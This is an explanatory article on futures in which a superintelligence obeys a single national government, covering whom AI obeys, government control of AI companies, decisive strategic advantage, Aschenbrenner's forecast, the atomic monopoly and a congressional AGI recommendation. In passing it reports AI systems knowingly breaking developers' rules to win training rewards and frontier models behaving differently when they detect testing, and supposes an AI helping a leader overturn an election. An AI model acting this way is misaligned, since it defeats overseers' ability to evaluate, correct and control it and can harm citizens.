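# Futures in Which Superintelligence Serves a Single National Government

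## What it means for superintelligence to serve a government

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced much of the subject's vocabulary, defined it as an intellect that far outperforms human minds in "virtually all domains of interest". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage before it, would match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Since 2024, some researchers, officials and writers have considered what would happen if the first superintelligence took orders from a single national government, in most accounts that of the United States or China. Some forecast this future, some recommend it, and some warn against it.

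Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. An AI's principal is the person or body whose orders and interests it exists to serve. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals that its makers or its principal intend. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides that work into three steps, each of which can fail. The principal has to work out what it wants and convey those goals to the AI, which then has to turn them into the right actions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to current systems that knowingly break their developers' rules in pursuit of the rewards used to train them.

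If all three steps succeed, the AI does what its principal wants, but this doesn't determine who the principal should be. Korinek and Balwit therefore distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals even if this harms others, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everybody it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, as its operator intended, but leaves the public more polarised. If a government operated a superintelligence, the people harmed could be its own citizens or anyone abroad. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, calculated that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence, even if American democracy kept full control of it.

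In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) treat alignment itself as a source of danger. An AI that is powerful enough to dominate humanity and does whatever its controllers ask would give them more power than anyone has had before, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human deserves that much trust. The argument assumes that only a few people control such a system, and it is much weaker if many rival systems of similar strength exist.

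AI companies already have to decide whom their models obey. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model follows users and developers (the businesses that build on it) except in certain categories of harmful request. The document centres on a chain of command, which determines whose orders a model follows when orders conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each instruction carries an authority level. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules at the top, but they can change the defaults below them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that whoever is at the top level can change the other rules. A company holds that position today, but if a government took it over, the same model would work for the state and be just as obedient as before.

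### Law, office, person or national interest

"Serving the government" can mean that an AI obeys the law, an office, the person who holds the office, or the nation's interest as officials see it. Most of the time, these lead to the same behaviour. But they would lead to different behaviour if, some weeks before an election, a president told a superintelligence to stop all work for the main opposition party, including drafting speeches, analysing voters and giving legal advice. A campaign that relied on the AI for most of its work would then hardly function.

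An AI that obeys the law would check the order against the constitution and the statutes. In the United States it would very probably refuse, since the government may not generally withhold a public service from citizens because of their politics. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for this design in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents in government to serve their principals only within the law, unlike "AI henchmen", which obey a law only when breaking it would put the principal at risk, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. They argue that the difference matters most in government, because legal immunity often shields officials and the state from lawsuits, so fear of liability would do little to restrain a henchman.

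A law-following AI would protect the party only as far as the law does. If the legislature passed a statute against the party and the courts upheld it, the AI would cut the party off. It would do the same if its makers had taught it to accept the president's own lawyers as the authority on what the constitution permits. More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields discussed the proposal for three days in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) are not meant to state a consensus.

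An AI that obeys an office would check only that the order came from the sitting president through the proper channels, and would then comply. If the opposition won anyway, the AI would obey the new president from the inauguration onward, and would carry out the same order against the party that had just lost if the new president gave it.

An AI that obeys the president as a person would also follow orders during the president's term, so it would look the same as one that obeys the office until the president lost an election. It would then keep following the former president's instructions and could help that person overturn the result, which is why writers on coups worry most about personal loyalty.

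The outcome is hardest to predict when the AI serves the national interest. If security officials believed that the party was a channel for foreign influence, the AI might cut it off without any order from the president. If they believed that excluding the party would wreck public trust in the election, the AI might resist the president. Someone has to tell the AI what the national interest is, and whoever does so holds the real power. OpenAI similarly says that it doesn't train its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone.

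An AI could also act without waiting for an order. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes an AI that follows instructions from one that grasps the intention behind them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes Paul Christiano's "intent alignment", in which an AI forms something like a hypothesis about what a person wants and acts on it. Such a system might drop the opposition party because it correctly guessed that this would please the president. A court or congressional committee would then have no written order to find.

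Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that every built-in legal constraint makes it harder for the principal, whoever the AI acts for, to achieve their goals, and they conclude that law-following AI will not arise by default. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that an AI obeys the law, even when instructed otherwise, before giving it any official power.

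### From customer to owner

How much a government can ask of an AI depends on its control over the company that makes the AI. A purchase contract gives it the least control, because the seller can attach conditions. Anthropic, an American company, supplied its Claude models for classified work but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* begins with the US Department of War's challenge to those limits in early 2026. A government can still put heavy pressure on a company when it buys most of what the company makes, which Bostrom notes is part of how Washington controls its arms manufacturers.

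Release approval gives the government a say over whether and when a model reaches the public, a power that Washington began to exercise in 2026. Officials can use this veto to keep a model off the market, but not to make it work for the state.

The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president order companies to accept government work for national defence and put it ahead of other business. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the act also covers the distribution of materials and facilities. Read literally, it might let a president claim so much compute (the chips and data centres that AI needs) that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. The government could do this without taking ownership of any company. It is disputed whether such a claim would stand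 without the consent of Congress and the courts.

Under joint management, officials work inside the company, sit on an oversight board or run a partnership with it. Bostrom thinks fast progress would push governments toward joint management because regulations take too long to write. He also thinks the outcome would depend more and more on the values and competence of the individuals in key posts. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* puts its superintelligence under a committee of company leaders and officials.

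Ownership is the strongest form of government control. Advocates of a state project usually cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought full nationalisation unlikely because several of the companies concerned were worth over a trillion dollars each and had tied their long-term plans to AI. They instead predicted "soft nationalisation", in which the state gradually tightens its control of a company through measures such as oversight, shared management and possibly buying a stake, and takes the company over only as a last resort. One reader objected that a government truly frightened of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. Cheng and Katzke agreed that full nationalisation might eventually happen, but expected softer measures for some years first.

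A government can also have a great deal of control over a laboratory without owning shares in it, and owning shares may give it very little. The Cairo Review's analysis treats authority over releases as the main point of contention, and finds that Beijing has many ways to make a private laboratory function as a national asset without taking it over. The chain of command is probably a better measure of whom a system serves than share ownership. A contract makes the government one of a model's customers, subject to the company's rules, whereas joint management or ownership can let officials rewrite those rules.

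### Decisive strategic advantage

The larger the advantage an obedient superintelligence gave its government, the more it would matter to the rest of the world. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

Such a position is called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and force large enough to impose one's will on all other actors. The term comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it means an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that the lead required changes over time, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000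 might not be enough today.

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines. The early Cold War offers a military parallel. For some years only the United States had atomic weapons and a practical way to deliver them, and several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower recoiled at how many people it would kill. Bostrom distinguished having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale includes willingness in the definition, so a weapon that a government would never use does not count. By that definition, the same technology might be decisive for one government and useless to another.

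The route from AI research to a decisive advantage runs through five steps, and critics dispute every one of them.

1. AI becomes good enough at AI research that each generation speeds up the next, and an intelligence explosion follows. The objections that *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists include doubtful assumptions about growth, shortages of compute and limits on how far a system can improve itself. The possibility has nonetheless moved into the mainstream. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic among their co-authors.

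2. One country pulls far ahead of the rest. Much depends on speed. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks, the leader would have no near rival. Pimpale expects today's kind of AI to need months or years, in which case several projects could rise together. Spies could also carry the leader's secrets abroad. Others reply that a slower rise could still be enough, if the leading project kept its own discoveries to itself while it drew on everyone else's.

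3. Better AI becomes better weapons. New weapons require physical experiments, energy and factories, and armed forces have to learn to use them. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite stress the delays of procurement and production.

4. The weapons take away a rival's power to strike back. Against a nuclear state this would mean finding its submarines and mobile launchers, or stopping nearly every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

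5. Rivals fail to act in time. They might sabotage the leading project or attack it, and Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a rival's coming dominance has led states into preventive war before.

The AI also has to remain under its government's control throughout, and Rendall and colleagues think a hurried race would make this less likely. The fourth step looks weakest while the rival has nuclear weapons at sea. Yet governments may act on the theory whether or not it is true. A state that expects to lose its deterrent could be quick to use force in a crisis.

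### Where AI stands in December 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence. Many researchers expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here. Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, own the leading models, and no government publicly runs a frontier project. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little guidance, do much of the engineering behind new AI, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be the start of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's Mythos is better than people at some kinds of hacking, and the Cairo Review article cites reports that the US National Security Agency has used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Alignment has improved more slowly than ability. Frontier models can often detect when somebody is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently as a result.

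Any account of a government in command of superintelligence, whether it is a forecast, a proposal, a work of fiction or a record of real events, has to answer four questions:

- Who gives the AI its orders, and does it obey that party as a matter of law, office, personal loyalty or national interest?
- How does the country get ahead, and is its lead decisive?
- What happens to other states, both the rivals that might catch up and those with no leading AI developer of their own?
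- What happens to democracy at home, once the people in charge can do without the cooperation of so many others?

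## Aschenbrenner's forecast of an American government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner answered these questions for the United States in *IV. The Project*, the fourth part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring from a team that studied how to align superintelligence. According to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He therefore has a financial interest in how people expect AI to develop.

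### From slow start to crash programme

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on how governments have behaved when a distant threat suddenly became immediate. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved emergency spending worth more than a tenth of the economy. The atomic bomb project followed a similar course. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, led to little more than a committee. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

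Aschenbrenner expects AI to go the same way. Leaps in ability persuade scientists, executives and officials that AGI is near. A frightening demonstration follows, perhaps an AI that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems by itself. By 2026 or 2027 people in Washington are asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI, and between late 2026 and 2028 the government starts one. The leading companies merge their efforts, Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. An intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

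### Why he would not leave it to a company

Aschenbrenner says he believes in the private sector and would almost never want the state heavily involved in an industry. He makes an exception for superintelligence because he thinks it will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. An AI company's unelected chief executive would then hold that military power. He argues that this executive could plausibly overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the company's staff, since AI would by then be doing most of their work.

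Aschenbrenner has little faith in boards to restrain chief executives, because AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

Aschenbrenner also worries about competition. A leading company might want to use part of its lead to make its system safe, but it could do so only if its rivals held back as well. He thinks regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week. He imagines a team whose alignment measurements are ambiguous. It could delay the next training run by three months, but according to the latest intelligence, China has stolen its model weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a government to decide whether to delay, though he admits he isn't confident it would decide well.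 He also thinks only a state could protect the data centres from attack and the weights from foreign spies.

### What the state would control, and who would command

The government could control the project without nationalising the AI companies. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the firms that own the data centres. The companies would agree to this "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Cheng and Katzke would call it soft nationalisation. His project would leave a great deal in private hands compared with nuclear weapons, for which private firms make components but may never possess a complete weapon. Once the danger had passed, companies would be free to develop civilian uses, much as Boeing used technology from its air force bombers in the 707 airliner.

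Aschenbrenner is less clear about who would give the orders. He wants a "sane chain of command" under the constitution, which suggests an AI that obeys an office within the law. He trusts the constitution because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, although the armed forces could have seized power at any time. During the war, neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat this secrecy, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. But he doesn't say who could overrule the president, and he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate.

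At least one of those checks depends on people, since a general can refuse an illegal order only if carrying it out requires a general. Aschenbrenner's objection to chief executives, that they would no longer need their employees, applies just as well to a president whose AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants.

The nuclear chain of command is a doubtful model for controlling superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to run such an effort, recommends mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. Yet in the United States the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility, whether a president or the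 head of an AI company. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with their own system. Copying the American system would move control of superintelligence from a chief executive to a single president, who would at least have to answer to voters.

### The offer to other countries

Close allies would join the project on terms like those of the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Roosevelt and Winston Churchill pooled their countries' atomic work. They also promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. In Aschenbrenner's version, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and the NATO countries would contribute their industry. He hopes the allies would also act as a check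 on the coalition's use of power.

Countries outside the coalition, including those that are not democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a commitment that the coalition would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on uses with military value. Aschenbrenner's models are the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The United States would enforce the bargain if it had to. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain what a country could do if the United States broke its side of it.

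### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction that the project will come whether or not anyone likes it, but he also calls the project the only sane option. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach contrasts Aschenbrenner's professed dislike of state involvement with his call for what Dubach considers the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history.

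The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. The prediction is wrong if Washington never takes charge, and the recommendation is wrong if a government project would be less safe or less accountable than the alternatives.

Most of Aschenbrenner's essay argues that the government should run the project because a state would handle security, safety and command better than a company. His prediction that it will do so also assumes that officials will agree with him once they understand what AI can do. He reports that most of his friends in San Francisco found the idea obvious after considering it, but this is weak evidence of what Congress will think. He also makes a more modest recommendation that depends on the prediction: if the government is going to step in anyway, it should do so a couple of years early rather than in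 the middle of an intelligence explosion. A prediction like this can also help to bring about what it describes, and in November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan-style programme for AGI.

### The timetable so far

By December 2026, Aschenbrenner's technical predictions had proved more accurate than his political ones. He correctly predicted that AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Dubach (2026) lists eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May, including near-perfect scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

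Aschenbrenner also expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year by about 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined by July. *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation that its author had Claude carry out in March, had prematurely called this forecast Aschenbrenner's clearest miss because the best figure at the time was $60 billion.

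Dubach also found eight failed predictions about politics and the economy. He concluded that stories with specific dates work well for regular trends, such as spending on data centres, and badly for elections and other political events. The political record has become more mixed since he wrote. In June the US government began to restrict the release of leading models. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos was close to the kind of shock Aschenbrenner had described. In October President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer. But according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), this is a task force that coordinates federal policy, and it does not build AI. The week before the appointment, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to largely police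 themselves.

US officials have invoked the Manhattan Project more readily than they have copied its methods. Gibbons recounts that in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November the administration launched the Genesis Mission, which CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* describes as a federal AI platform with selected companies as partners. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post objects that Washington owned the wartime project but is merely a tenant of private industry in this one.

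The United States has no publicly known merged laboratory, and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars to build one. At the end of October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) was still calling for government ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it hasn't failed. Events so far fit a weaker version, in which the government supervises companies that continue to own and build the AI.

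Aschenbrenner's most important technical error may be his prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would lag a couple of years behind the leaders. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) judged in June that three of his major predictions were on track and only this one was clearly wrong. The best open models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind. If that continues, a secret government project could not keep a given level of ability to itself for long.

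### Why a state project is not inevitable

Some critics accept that AI will be vital to military power but doubt that the state will take it over, because the same reasoning would have predicted government projects that never happened. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, and a country with electricity could easily overpower one without it. But private inventors and companies developed electricity, and private companies still produce most of it in the United States. Steel, explosives and computing are also mostly in private hands, and the government is often not the largest customer. The government protects its military advantage by guarding the last few steps of production. A foreign power with plenty of steel and electricity can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the state oversees nearly everything from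 the raw material to the finished bomb.

The disagreement is therefore about whether advanced AI is more like electricity or a bomb. A model might become dangerous only when someone combines it with secret data, special software and military equipment. The armed forces could then buy the model like anyone else and classify whatever they added to it. But if anyone who holds the weights can tell the AI to design a weapon or break into a network, the government has a strong reason to keep the weights themselves secret.

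Those who side with Aschenbrenner point out that AI has a bottleneck much like uranium enrichment, because training a leading model takes an enormous and expensive collection of chips. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that electricity is not the only precedent, since the state was heavily involved in space exploration and telecommunications as well as nuclear weapons. She also cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help.

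The comparison with electricity was stronger in 2024, when a model needed a lot of extra software to finish even a modest programming task. Today's agents need much less, and Mythos's skill at hacking doesn't depend on special military equipment. This makes government involvement more likely, but it doesn't show that the government will merge the companies or take them over. So far it has relied on contracts and restrictions. The government could also act too late. If many companies and countries already had the chips and the knowledge by the time officials became alarmed, seizing one laboratory would not stop the others.

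### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent is the Manhattan Project. For four years after it succeeded, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, which is about the closest historical parallel to the position he wants the country to hold with superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly.

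The arsenal was small. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives the official figures, which the government had kept secret for decades. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but in both the number of bombs grows quickly only from 1948.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
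| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The early arsenal was even weaker than these figures suggest. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs but none fully assembled. Each bomb weighed over five tons, and the military history site Weapons and Warfare reports that a trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one. A B-29 bomber could carry only one bomb.

In the United States, Congress transferred the nuclear weapons programme from the army to a civilian, five-member Atomic Energy Commission through the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. Few people could check what the commission did. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the act's principal author, complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon thought the question was fundamental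 to democratic government, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

The act's limits on sharing atomic information also shut out Britain, America's closest ally, although British scientists had worked on the bomb. Congress passed the act without knowing about the secret Quebec Agreement between the two countries' leaders. Britain went on to build its own bomb. Aschenbrenner's coalition would need a firmer basis than an agreement between two leaders that a legislature could undo without knowing it existed.

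The United States did offer to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make them. Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan five days after Baruch presented it. He wanted to ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the United States refused to surrender its bombs before adequate controls existed because it feared the Soviet troops in Europe while its own army was going home.

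The UN's atomic commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union, which abstained, could block it in the Security Council. Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes messages from his papers which show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, revised their counter-proposals with care and even added international inspection. The account suggests that Stalin mainly wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly. Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

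American nuclear threats achieved little. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, told Molotov to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov responded with jokes of his own. The historian Gregg Herken, quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, interprets them as a signal that the bomb would not win any concessions. In 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman moved B-29s to Europe, but the blockade lasted until May 1949.

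Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the ability of any country outside its alliances to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. It had lasted about as long as the three or four years that two senior American government scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted during the war as the most it could last, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Calls for war continued after the test, and in August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly that the country should be willing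 to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman's government disowned the speech, and a few days later Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

### What would be different with superintelligence

In the early years of the nuclear age, the United States had too few atomic bombs to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. Superintelligence would be much easier to multiply, because anyone with the weights and enough chips could run thousands of copies. Factory capacity would still limit the supply of any weapons it designed.

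Bombs are also useful for little except destruction. They couldn't be used to occupy Poland or discover what Stalin was planning, and the Soviet army already held much of Eastern Europe. A superintelligence could spy, sabotage networks, write propaganda and help administer a country. This is probably the most important difference, so the failure of atomic diplomacy is not very reassuring.

Owning the bomb also did not help the United States pull further ahead. Norris (2013) points out in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance in nuclear weapons, and the Americans never exploited their superiority. In a fast enough intelligence explosion, however, a lead of a few months might matter more than a four-year lead did in the 1940s. If the explosion were slower, a rival could catch up as Stalin did.

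A president might also have fewer moral qualms about ordering an attack. Eisenhower recoiled at the death toll of a preventive atomic war, but a superintelligence might be able to disable a rival's laboratories and weapons with little bloodshed.

Other obstacles would be at least as large as they were for Truman. Rival governments would again start crash programmes and might sabotage the American one. They would also be better armed, since China and Russia have large nuclear arsenals today, whereas the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons until it ended the American monopoly in 1949.

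Rivals would also have the same reasons to distrust an American offer. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan while it alone had the bomb, but the bargains that Aschenbrenner takes as his models came after that monopoly had ended. Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in 1953, and by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and shared Washington's interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

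## The recommendation to Congress for a Manhattan-style programme

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its more than thirty recommendations, and it came five months after Aschenbrenner published his forecast of such a programme. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to advise it on how economic ties with China affect national security, and the commission can only make recommendations.

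The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommends that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give items the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings for government defence orders. A manufacturer with a DX-rated order for chips or transformers must give it priority over orders with the lower rating and over civilian orders.

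The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that these would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half describes AGI as most researchers understand it, and the second half is close to superintelligence. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objects that this makes it unclear what achieving the goal would mean. A programme could build systems that match ordinary professionals but are still far from surpassing the best of them.

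Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) the following February that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies. This is closer to soft nationalisation than to state ownership. He said the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". The commissioners did not specify who in Washington would command the AGI, or what would happen to other countries once the United States had it.

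### The evidence for a race

The USCC set out its evidence in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The chapter describes China as investing heavily in AI but mostly behind the United States, which led in advanced chips, total compute and AI models. Each country had some advantages in data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the world's cloud computing market, and the three largest Chinese providers held about 8%. The commission thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips on its own, at least with current technology.

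It also gave reasons why the lead might not last. By one estimate, China had put more than $150 billion of state-led investment into its chip industry since 2014. The electronics company Huawei had lost access to Google's apps and many American components in 2019, but five years later it was still making competitive phones with its own operating system. The commission feared that Huawei could do the same in AI, where it was developing both chips and the software to run on them.

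None of this shows that China was racing to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that it was, but Obsolete found that the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation. The report also contains technical mistakes, such as repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. China's 2017 national plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry implied fairly normal industrial growth. A witness told Congress, in testimony published by Brookings, that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and wanted to use AI throughout the economy.

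Kuiken's own argument depends less on evidence of a Chinese project. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought. This is a reasonable argument for watching China closely and preparing a response, but a weaker one for openly declaring a race, because the declaration could give Beijing a reason to start a programme it didn't have. Obsolete compares the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded more missiles to catch up with the Soviet Union, which had only four long-range ones.

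Even if the United States won the race to AGI, it would face a difficult decision about whether to stop China from catching up. In a comment reproduced by Obsolete, the pseudonymous writer Gwern imagines that the country reaches AGI a year before China, which then starts a crash programme. The United States could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, threatening air strikes, selling China a licence or simply enjoying the economic growth. Gwern questions the point of winning if the country isn't willing to do anything that would stop China from catching up.

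The commission's staff have since paid more attention to competition in the industrial use of AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by a research working group, argues that China gains valuable industrial data by using AI across its factories. China could build an advantage from that data even if American controls on training chips succeeded. A crash programme to train the most capable model would do little to prevent this.

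### What Congress did with it

Two years after the recommendation, Congress had not created the programme but had ordered the Pentagon to study the subject. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, records that a provision of the annual defence act became law on 18 December 2025. The provision required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026.

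According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee must draw up a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and consider how commanders could override such AI. It must also examine whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, which Helberg had already treated as fact. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

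Congress also responded to the danger of theft. Another section of the act directs a centre at the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign governments, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The commission moved on to other priorities. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal for a single agency to run export controls and sanctions.

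### Ending private frontier training without nationalisation

A president might be able to go beyond studies and guidance without buying the AI companies. The commission's DX rating rests on the Defense Production Act, which, on Hastings-Woodhouse's reading, might also let a president reserve the compute needed for the largest training runs.

Companies outside the project would keep their shareholders, employees and existing models, but couldn't train a new frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a de facto ban and thinks the result could resemble nationalisation in practice. In the fictional *AI 2027*, the government uses the Defense Production Act in a similar way to move compute from trailing companies to the leading one.

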